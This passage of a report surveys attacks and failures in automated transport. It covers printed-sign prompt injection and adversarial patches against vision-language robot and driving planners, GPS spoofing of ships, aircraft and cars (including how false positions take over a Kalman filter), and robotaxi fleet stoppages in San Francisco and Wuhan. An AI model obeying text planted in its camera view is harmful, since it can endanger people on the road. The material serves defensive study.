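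*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested printed signs on models that plan a robot arm's movements. The signs succeeded 27% of the time with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Newer models are also vulnerable if the attacker adapts the image to them. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), which did not involve driving, such images succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

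Adversarial images without readable words can also mislead driving systems built on vision-language models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, put calculated patterns on a simulated bus shelter and billboard. Three driving models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% normally. The errors lasted six to eight sampled frames in a row, or three to four seconds, so voting across a few frames would not have removed them.

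A car that ignores all text to avoid being misled will also miss real warnings. Chang and colleagues tested a filter that removed all embedded instructions, and it blocked every helpful message along with every misleading one. Their alternative uses three calls to the model. The first lists the text in the scene, the second judges whether the text is a legitimate warning, and the third plans the action. With this method, misleading text succeeded only about 2.5% of the time, and most models followed over 95% of the helpful messages.

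Those figures come from image editing and simulated household tasks. For driving, the team tested the defence on only a few edited street scenes. The defence also needs three model calls instead of one. If each call took half a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel an extra 14 metres before it reacted.

In *Repeat-After-Me*, simpler defences, such as telling the model to treat the image as data or blurring the picture, did not reduce the attacks' success rate to near zero on all three models. The attackers had not adapted their images to these defences. Limiting what the language model can make the car do may be more dependable. If separate software using radar or lidar stops the car from entering an occupied crossing, a misleading sign can delay the car or send it the wrong way but can't easily make it hit someone.

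### Whether such attacks have caused crashes

None of these studies reports a real crash caused by an altered sign or a written instruction. They are experiments rather than searches of accident records, so they can't rule out that one has happened. An investigator might also miss the cause, because stickers can look like ordinary graffiti and, as Burbano and colleagues point out, an attacker could show a message on a removable display and then delete it.

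Stealing a stop sign is a simpler way to cause a crash at a junction. It takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it endangers human drivers too. An adversarial sign is more useful to an attacker who wants to affect only automated vehicles, or to avoid notice while many of them pass. That attacker would probably have to test the sign first on the software the targeted vehicles use, because the published attacks transferred poorly between cars.

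### Tyres on Russian bombers

Armies were hiding equipment and building decoys long before computers could recognise images. Camouflage has the same aim as a hiding attack, and a decoy has the same aim as a false sign. Camouflage and decoys may now need to fool software as well as people.

In August 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at Engels Air Base. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats Moore's statement as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare the view ahead with a stored image. The Defense Post (2024) calls this only the likely aim, and neither account shows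 that the tyres saved an aircraft.

Protecting a bomber with tyres is easier than altering a road sign in several ways. The air force owns the aircraft and can cover as much of it as it likes, and it doesn't matter if people notice. The tyres also don't have to produce a particular wrong answer. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped their images less carefully, the stickers produced the chosen wrong answer in 70% of images but some wrong answer in 90%. But the defender can't normally test whether the tyres fool the enemy's missile, and the enemy can add pictures of tyre-covered bombers to its data.

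A cheaper kind of decoy may fool drones that use vision-language models. In the police car test, Burbano and colleagues put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car, and the model identified it as the police car. A military drone could make the same mistake with a lorry labelled as a missile launcher, endangering the people inside. This is conjecture, and a drone that also checks shape or heat would be harder to fool.

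Image tricks are also less useful against weapons that don't need to recognise their targets. A missile aimed at the coordinates of a parked bomber can hit it even if the aircraft is covered in tyres, unless the defender also spoofs the missile's satellite navigation.

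## False satellite positions sent to ships, aircraft and vehicles

Armed forces broadcast false satellite signals to throw enemy drones and missiles off course, and nearby ships and airliners receive them too. These signals have already disrupted transport on a large scale, unlike altered road signs. They probably contributed to the grounding of a container ship in 2025, and they affected hundreds of ships a day during the 2026 war with Iran. Experiments suggest they could also steer a driverless car off the road, but this is not known to have happened in traffic.

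### How a receiver calculates its position

Each navigation satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the exact time. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance. A timing error of one microsecond therefore becomes a distance error of about 300 metres:

299,792,458 metres per second × 0.000001 seconds ≈ 300 metres

The receiver's own clock is usually too cheap to be accurate to a microsecond, so the receiver treats the clock error *b* as a fourth unknown, along with its three coordinates. It needs at least four satellites to solve for all four:

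Measured distance to a satellite = true distance + speed of light × b

If every signal arrives one microsecond late, the receiver treats the delay as a clock error, so it calculates the right position but the wrong time. If the signals are late by different amounts, the calculated position changes. Someone who controls the signals can therefore change the position the receiver calculates, the time or both.

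Satellite navigation signals are easy to overpower. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs more than 20,000 kilometres away. A transmitter of the same power 20 kilometres away is about 1,000 times closer, so its signal arrives about a million times stronger, because strength falls with the square of distance.

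Spoofing replaces satellite signals with counterfeits, so the receiver calculates a false position, whereas jamming drowns out the real signals with noise and leaves the receiver with no usable position. In *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), the airline industry body IATA considers spoofing the greater risk, because crews notice jamming almost immediately but may get no warning of a false position.

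### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

According to India Seatrade News, on 9 May 2025 several ships in the Red Sea reported hours of GPS interference to UK Maritime Trade Operations, a service that advises merchant shipping. The next day the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off the Saudi port of Jeddah.

The main evidence of spoofing comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's position to other vessels. The recorded track contains large jumps and at one point puts the ship about 80 kilometres inland (Maritime Risk International, *Spoofing grounding*, 2025). The tracking company Windward judged spoofing the likely cause (Schuler, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*, 2025). Two days later a second company, Pole Star Global, reached the same conclusion (Schuler, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference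 Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, 2025). Its analyst used the word "jamming" but described fake signals that gave the crew a wrong position, which is spoofing.

Early reports disagreed about where the ship was. Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* put it about 100 nautical miles from Jeddah, while others put it close to the port. False AIS positions may have caused the disagreement.

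The ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed spoofing when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, and no official accident report appears to be public. The track is good evidence that the ship was broadcasting false positions, but not that the crew steered by them. A position 80 kilometres inland is obviously wrong, and a crew that noticed it could have switched to radar and visual bearings. An error of a few hundred metres would be harder to notice and more dangerous near a shoal. Interference probably contributed to the grounding, but the published evidence doesn't explain how.

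Interference near an accident may not have caused it. On 17 June 2025, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* highlighted false positions, but Lloyd's List dated the interference with Front Eagle's AIS to more than 24 hours before the collision. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry, citing preliminary information, blamed a misjudgement by one of the ships, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025).

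### Interference during the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships, according to Windward figures in Hunt's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (2026). Some ships appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. By 3 March another company, Lloyd's List Intelligence, had logged 1,735 incidents affecting 655 vessels, most lasting three or four hours. The two companies evidently count affected ships differently.

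Iran was probably not the only country interfering with signals. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf are experiencing navigation problems* suggested that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might also have been doing so, to protect themselves from satellite-guided weapons.

The interference continued for months. An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). Most of these ships can't have been passing through the strait. Figures in UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) imply only about 640 full transits in the 30 days from early June, or 21 a day. UKMTO counts only ships that broadcast AIS, but the 970 probably included many ships waiting at anchor or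 sailing elsewhere in the area.

### Wrong positions and times in aircraft

Aircraft in IATA's data programme lost GPS signals a provisional 57.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021. These figures come from aircraft data rather than pilots' reports, but they miss many cases of spoofing because they count lost signals.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to an airport, according to Aviation Week figures relayed in RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The real number is almost certainly much higher, because monitoring data presented at a workshop of ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency, suggest that pilots report only 2.6% to 8.1% of the interference that sensors detect. If the same rates applied to EASA's count, 6,000 reports would represent roughly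 74,000 to 230,000 incidents.

A false position can cause an aircraft's ground-proximity warning system to give false alarms. The system looks up the terrain around the aircraft's calculated position in a database and compares it with the aircraft's altitude and path. If spoofing places the aircraft among mountains, the system can sound a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is flying safely over the sea. IATA also lists the opposite failure, in which the system gives no warning when it should.

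Spoofed signals can also change an aircraft's clock, since many aircraft take their time from GPS. The text-message link between pilots and controllers depends on accurate time, so a wrong clock can disable it. Hunt reports that pilots sometimes disconnect the clock from GPS by hand.

The effects of spoofing can last long after an aircraft leaves the area. In a sample of 397 transatlantic flights spoofed over the Black Sea, about 10% still had no reliable satellite position when they entered oceanic airspace after crossing Europe, according to the ICAO workshop material.

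Pilots who receive false satellite positions can still control the aircraft and navigate with inertial instruments, ground beacons and help from controllers. The greater danger may be that they stop trusting their alarms. Ron Hay, who heads the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that false warnings were becoming normal. A crew that has repeatedly silenced false terrain warnings may hesitate when a warning is real, much as commanders reportedly overrode warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

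### How a false position can take over a combined system

Driverless cars use other sensors as well as satellites to work out their position. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and turning, which lets the computer estimate how far the car has moved since its last known position. The computer can also compare camera or lidar data with a stored map. Drones often combine satellite and inertial data too, and some add camera images.

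A common method of merging these data is the *Kalman filter*. It predicts the vehicle's position from its motion, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

New estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

P is the square of the prediction's uncertainty, and R is the square of the measurement's. The filter gives the measurement more weight, K, when the prediction is less certain. A typical filter also discards any measurement that differs from the prediction by more than about 1.96 × √(P + R), which should remove gross errors.

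The table assumes a satellite position with an uncertainty of 10 centimetres. The numbers are illustrative.

| Uncertainty of the prediction | Weight of the satellite position (K) | Largest difference accepted | Resulting shift in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 20% | 22 cm | 4 cm |
| 10 cm | 50% | 28 cm | 14 cm |
| 30 cm | 90% | 62 cm | 56 cm |

In the last row, one false position can move the estimate by 56 centimetres. The filter's calculated uncertainty then falls to about 9.5 centimetres, because the formula treats every accepted measurement as useful information. A correct lidar position with the same 10-centimetre uncertainty would now differ from the estimate by 56 centimetres. This exceeds the limit, which has fallen to 27 centimetres, so the filter would discard the correct measurement and keep the false one. In the first row, the lidar position would differ by only 4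 centimetres, so the filter would accept it and move the estimate back towards the correct position.

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found this take-over effect in the positioning software of Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. They used sensor recordings from six drives and replaced the satellite positions with false ones. These usually had little effect on the combined position estimate. Even when they calculated the most effective false positions, 71% of attempts on a real recording moved the estimate by less than 50 centimetres, while a car would need to be more than 90 centimetres off to leave the road. But when sensor noise had made the estimate uncertain, the error could grow exponentially.

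The FusionRipper attack exploited those moments. Within two minutes, it produced a position error large enough to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. On the Apollo recording, random false positions produced errors that large in only 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts, respectively. In a simulator, a car running the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier or a stop sign.

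The headline rates somewhat overstate how well the attack works, because the team chose the best settings for each recording after trying many. When the team instead chose settings in advance from other drives, the averages fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The team did not attack a real car and could not say whether Waymo's cars had the same weakness. They warned 29 companies, of which 17 began investigating and one started work on a fix, according to Synced (2021).

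Zhang, Cheng and colleagues later found, in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), that acceleration and high speed made such attacks easier. With allowances for inaccurate signals and slow reactions, their method succeeded in 82% of off-road attempts and 73.5% of wrong-way attempts, compared with 59.5% and 45.5% for FusionRipper. They also made a small self-driving vehicle hit the kerb in tests at 1 to 4 metres per second (at most 14 km/h). For legal reasons, they used software rather than radio to insert the false positions.

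Real radio spoofing may be much less precise. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, says spoofing is often accurate only to about a metre, whereas the largest typical error that Shen and colleagues tested was about 17 centimetres. Their success rates therefore can't be applied directly to cars in traffic.

### The American drone Iran captured in 2011

In December 2011 Iran displayed an apparently intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer said specialists had jammed its control link and then fed it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran as if returning to its base. American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither government has published flight data that would show which account is correct.

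Iran's claim is possible, since researchers have spoofed other drones in tests, as Shen and colleagues note. But military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge than civilian ones, and a drone with inertial navigation could check satellite signals against it. Iran clearly obtained the drone, but its explanation remains disputed.

### Authentication, inertial backup and cross-checks

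Satellites can sign their messages much as a publisher signs a software update. Europe's Galileo system began offering this to civilian users in 2025. A receiver that checks the signature can reject an invented message, but an attacker can still record a genuine one and rebroadcast it. The signature stays valid, but the signal arrives late, and a delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the measured distance. Authentication also doesn't prevent jamming.

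Inertial sensors receive no outside signals, so nobody can jam them by radio, but their position estimates drift. If an accelerometer reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high, the position error after a time *t* is ½ × 0.001 × t², or 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. An error of 180 metres may be tolerable for a ship in open water, but not for a car in a three-metre lane. Many systems also use satellite positions to correct their inertial sensors, so slow spoofing can corrupt this backup before anyone notices.

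Older navigation methods also help, and Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has urged ships to make sure they can navigate without GPS. Armies would find this harder. According to The National, Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the parliamentary hearing that soldiers with maps and compasses would be less effective because 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space.

Software can also compare the movement implied by satellite signals with the movement measured by the vehicle's own sensors. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used this comparison to detect gradual spoofing, with F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1 on two sets of real vehicle data. In the second set, which contained only two attacks, the software detected the start of each within four measurements. *Development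 of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a false track can evade this kind of check if it follows real roads and matches the vehicle's actual motion, and proposes also comparing the satellite track with camera images.

Cameras can also check whether the car is still in its lane, a defence that Shen, Luo and colleagues developed in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*. This check is reasonably independent of the satellites, but worn markings can make it unreliable, and an attacker could try to deceive the camera too. Even perfect detection of an attack would not give the car its true position. Shen and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a car without a reliable position may be unable to find the hard shoulder and may have to stop in the middle of a motorway lane.

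## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless taxis stopped in traffic lanes in Wuhan, a city in central China, some on elevated ring roads. Three months earlier, during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars had waited at dark junctions and held up an ambulance and two fire crews. There is no public evidence that anyone attacked either fleet.

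### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut electricity to about a third of San Francisco. More than 130,000 customers lost power, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, and traffic lights went out across the area.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The assistant advises the car but doesn't drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The car waits until the advice arrives. Waymo introduced these checks when its fleet was small, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

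Most of the timeline comes from Waymo's own account (2026) and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), both filed with California's utilities regulator. The SFMTA filing draws on fire, police and dispatch records. The mayor's text messages come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
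|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4:00 | Waymo tells the San Francisco Chronicle that it is still carrying passengers |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
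| 5:43 | Dispatchers report a Waymo car blocking the way to a fire near Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine there |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time |
| 8:24 | Waymo's co-chief executive tells Lurie that all the reported locations are clear |

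Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., but firefighters had to move one of them at 2:20, and emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline at around 3:00. By 8:00 they had made 31 calls and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

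The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. These counts are probably too low, because staff had more urgent work than filing reports. Emergency calls rose by about 40%, but most were unrelated to Waymo, and nobody can say how much of the general delay its cars caused. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

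### What "over 1500" counts

Waymo reported 1,593 stops by its robotaxis. The regulator counts a stop when a car stands still for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo also reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, can't be right that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The average was about 1.9 stops per car, though some cars may not have stopped at all, and the number that did is not public.

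The number of stops is only a rough guide to the disruption. Waymo says the count includes cars caught in ordinary congestion, and that only a manual review could show whether a car needed the help it received. A two-minute stop also counts the same as a 40-minute one. If every stop had lasted two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours. If the stops had averaged ten minutes, the total would have been 266 hours.

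According to Waymo, more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining cases, somebody had to fetch the car. SFCTA reports at least 63 of these cases, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. Some of those cars had parked out of the way.

Waymo at first refused to give any of these numbers, calling them trade secrets at a regulator's conference on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released them three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March it still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars there are for each remote assistant, or when it would have more capacity. The city also wants the location of each stop, to see which emergency routes the cars blocked.

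### How a backlog builds

Waymo did disclose one useful number at the hearing. About 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. It has not said how long they need for each request. Suppose it is 30 seconds. Then

Capacity = 70 × (60 ÷ 30) = 140 requests a minute

As long as fewer than 140 requests arrive each minute, cars get an answer almost at once. If 200 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, so a new one waits about 4.3 minutes (600 ÷ 140). The wait passes the regulator's two-minute threshold in less than five minutes.

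The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Capacity per minute | Requests per minute | Queue after ten minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 200 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| Each request takes 35 seconds | 120 | 200 | 800 | 6.7 minutes |
| 20 more staff | 180 | 200 | 200 | 1.1 minutes |
| Cars skip half of their requests | 140 | 100 | 0 | Almost none |

Five extra seconds per request lengthen the wait by more than half, and a junction full of stopped cars probably takes longer to assess than an empty one. But a real queue would not keep growing at a steady rate, because a waiting car sends no new requests, and 600 waiting cars would be nearly three-quarters of those in the blackout area.

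Queues also take time to clear. If requests fell to 100 a minute, a queue of 600 would take 15 minutes to clear. Requests also continue after the service is suspended, because cars still have to cross dark junctions to park or return to a depot. That may be why so many reports reached the city after 5:55.

According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stoppage during the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. The timing supports his view, since a backlog is far easier to prevent in its first few minutes than to clear later, and Waymo had seen lights go dark five hours before the surge.

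CBS News instead says the cars stopped because they lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. That may have happened to some of them. But a surge of requests couldn't have reached Waymo without a working network, so the backlog of requests probably explains more of the stops.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Wuhan cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Police began receiving calls about them at 8:57 p.m., according to *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a report by the Hong Kong outlet HK01. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reported that a preliminary investigation found more than 100 cars had stopped. A later Chinese account puts the number at about 80 to 100.

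The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reported that the cars stopped where they were instead of pulling over. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stuck on the elevated Third Ring Road with lorries passing quickly on both sides. Lu's calls from the car's screen kept disconnecting. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the hard shoulder, but Lu didn't dare get out until police and company staff arrived at about 11 p.m. The doors worked in the cars that passengers described, but getting out in the middle lane of a fast road can be more dangerous than staying in the car.

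Police reported no injuries. WIRED reported at least three crashes, according to Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*. In one, a driver hit a stopped robotaxi after the car ahead swerved around it at the last moment.

The Wuhan stoppage was more dangerous than the San Francisco one because traffic was moving faster. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 17 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 69 metres from 80 km/h. A driver who first sees a stopped robotaxi when the car in front swerves may have much less than 69 metres.

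Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, puts it at about 400. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 1,000 for Baidu's whole fleet, with hundreds in Wuhan, so the larger figure may describe the company rather than the city. Depending on which Wuhan figure is right, between a tenth and a quarter of the local cars stopped.

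### What is known about the cause

The police's preliminary finding of a "system failure" is the only official one, and the term could cover almost any cause. Reuters reported at the time that the investigation was continuing.

Several later accounts attribute the stoppage to a lost connection. The most specific, 凤凰网科技's July article *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states without naming a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre that stopped them where they were. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Zhu based this on the pattern of stops rather than on Baidu's records.

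The theory is plausible but unconfirmed. Some of what passengers saw supports it. A recorded message in Lu's car attributed the problem to a "network issue", and the car could evidently still drive, since it moved to the hard shoulder. Another passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system, though a car might display that after losing its connection.

Baidu had not published a cause or details of its repairs by early September, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). City transport officials had promised on 2 April to make the findings public. Since 18 August, Baidu's updated terms of service have listed network failures, power failures and hacking as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride.

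The service closed across Wuhan on 1 April. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) cites people who said Chinese authorities also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide, so for a time Baidu's competitors could not add cars either. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that by 3 August people could again hail a car in three Wuhan districts, though users in one of them found that no car came.

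In November, eight months after the failure, Wuhan still did not have its full service back. Local officials said Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). It is unclear how this fits with the August rides, which may have been part of a trial or of a service that later shrank again.

### Why a safe stop becomes dangerous in a fleet

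When a single robotaxi's software can't handle a situation, stopping is usually the right choice. A stationary car can't run anybody over, other drivers can generally get round it, and somebody will come to move it. Engineers who consider each car separately can reasonably approve stopping as a minimal risk manoeuvre for these reasons.

Suppose an operator has ten recovery crews and each needs half an hour to remove a car. If 100 cars break down on different days of the year, each blocks its lane for about 30 minutes. If all 100 stop at the same time, the crews need ten rounds, and the last ten cars block their lanes for five hours. The yearly average of breakdowns per car would be the same in both cases.

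Stopped cars delay emergency vehicles in a similar way. If one stopped car blocks a junction in an imaginary city with 1,000 junctions, an ambulance that passes ten junctions has a 1% chance of meeting it. If stopped cars block 50 junctions, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An ambulance can often squeeze past, so the chance of a serious delay is smaller, but it still rises steeply with the number of stopped cars.

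Fifty cars would hardly ever stop together by coincidence, but the cars in a fleet share software, maps, a mobile network and support staff, so a failure in one of these can stop many of them at once. A malicious update would also reach the whole fleet through a shared route. Baidu had already suspended Apollo Go in Wuhan in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to 金融科技日报.

Remote assistants are supposed to help when a car's software can't determine what to do. The San Francisco blackout created a need for that help but also made it harder to provide, because power failed at some of Waymo's own facilities and the hotline for emergency crews was overloaded. If press accounts are right, the cars in Wuhan could not reach remote assistants at all, so having more of them would not have helped.

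Experts disagree about the remedy. Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make companies keep a reserve for catastrophic failures. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that letting the cars proceed without requesting confirmation could have resolved the jams.

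Riggs's answer is better for dark traffic lights, which cars meet in large numbers exactly when assistants are busiest, but Cummings's is better for situations the designers didn't foresee, where a car acting on its own judgement may act wrongly. In both cases, a car most needs to be able to reach the side of the road without help, so that a long queue for assistance delays passengers but doesn't block the lane. A car can't always pull over, because a narrow street may have no free kerb and a car with a false satellite position may not find the hard shoulder.

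### Repairs and rules

Waymo changed its software and its procedures. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise. Its product director told the March hearing that the company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to send a request about each light, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Marking a region this way corresponds to the last row of the table in the queue example, where it works better than hiring 20 people.

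The update removes a human check. It also relies on another shared component, a message that reaches every car. If somebody marks the wrong region, or the mobile network fails before the message goes out, all the cars will have the wrong information at the same time.

San Francisco can't impose its own requirements, because the state regulates driverless cars. The city has asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, exercises with fire and police departments, and the release of data on stops. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety issues that the current rulemaking needed to address. That position is weak, because a Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and the company later apologised to the city for being hard to reach.

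California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The rules let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operations without shutting down the whole service, and let police cite a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Both powers apply mainly after something has gone wrong, but San Francisco wants proof beforehand that companies are prepared.

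China's planned mandatory national standard for automated driving deals more directly with remote help. It would require a car to handle a situation sensibly with its own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Its drafters completed the version for final approval on 16 June 2026, but it was still a non-binding draft when 凤凰网科技 described it in July. A separate bill, which China's legislature first considered on 25 August, would make manufacturers and importers answer for traffic offences committed in automated mode unless they can show that the system was not responsible.

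UN Regulation 157 has set requirements for the minimal risk manoeuvre since 2021. But it covers cars with a human driver who can take over, and neither the United States nor China belongs to the agreement behind it. The UN was working on a broader regulation for cars without a driver when the Wuhan fleet stopped.

None of these measures, as described, limits how many cars may stop at once. A regulator could, for instance, require an operator to show that its fleet would clear every traffic lane within ten minutes of losing its network connection. Koopman and Cummings argue for something similar, that companies should face additional permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

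### The freeway suspension and Waymo's safety record

In November 2026 Waymo had the opposite problem: its cars kept going when they should have stopped. On 5 November three of them drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city that had them. Rides on ordinary streets continued.

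Waymo thought it had already fixed this flaw. After seven of its cars entered closed freeway lanes on 18 May, it had recalled its entire fleet of 3,871 vehicles for a software update. According to the recall notice, this happened partly because the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

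Engineers can make the software readier to proceed so that fewer cars stall in a blackout, but they also need it to stop readily enough to protect road workers. Because thousands of cars run the same software, an error in either direction is likely to appear in many of them.

Waymo's overall record is nevertheless very good. The company calculates that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 95% fewer serious crashes, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). If those figures are right, Waymo's cars would have 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 1,000. The San Francisco blackout would have had to hurt hundreds of people to cancel out such a benefit, and there is no report that a stalled Waymo car injured anyone that day. Taking the cars off city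 streets because of the blackout would probably lead to more deaths.

But a crash rate per mile doesn't measure how a fleet behaves in a disaster. Crash statistics don't count a patient waiting for a delayed ambulance, and nearly all of the miles come from ordinary days. Waymo has been through very few blackouts on this scale and no major earthquake in San Francisco, where the 1906 earthquake started fires that destroyed much of the city. The emergency exercises that the city has asked for would provide some of the missing evidence without waiting for another disaster.

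## How one failure could spread from transport to a military deployment: a worked scenario

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines around the world cancelled thousands of flights, and Delta Air Lines took five days to recover. Investigators and journalists have since traced most of the steps from an error in one small file to the grounded aircraft. It is much less certain that a failure could spread from civilian transport to a military deployment, and no software fault is known to have done so.

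### The CrowdStrike outage

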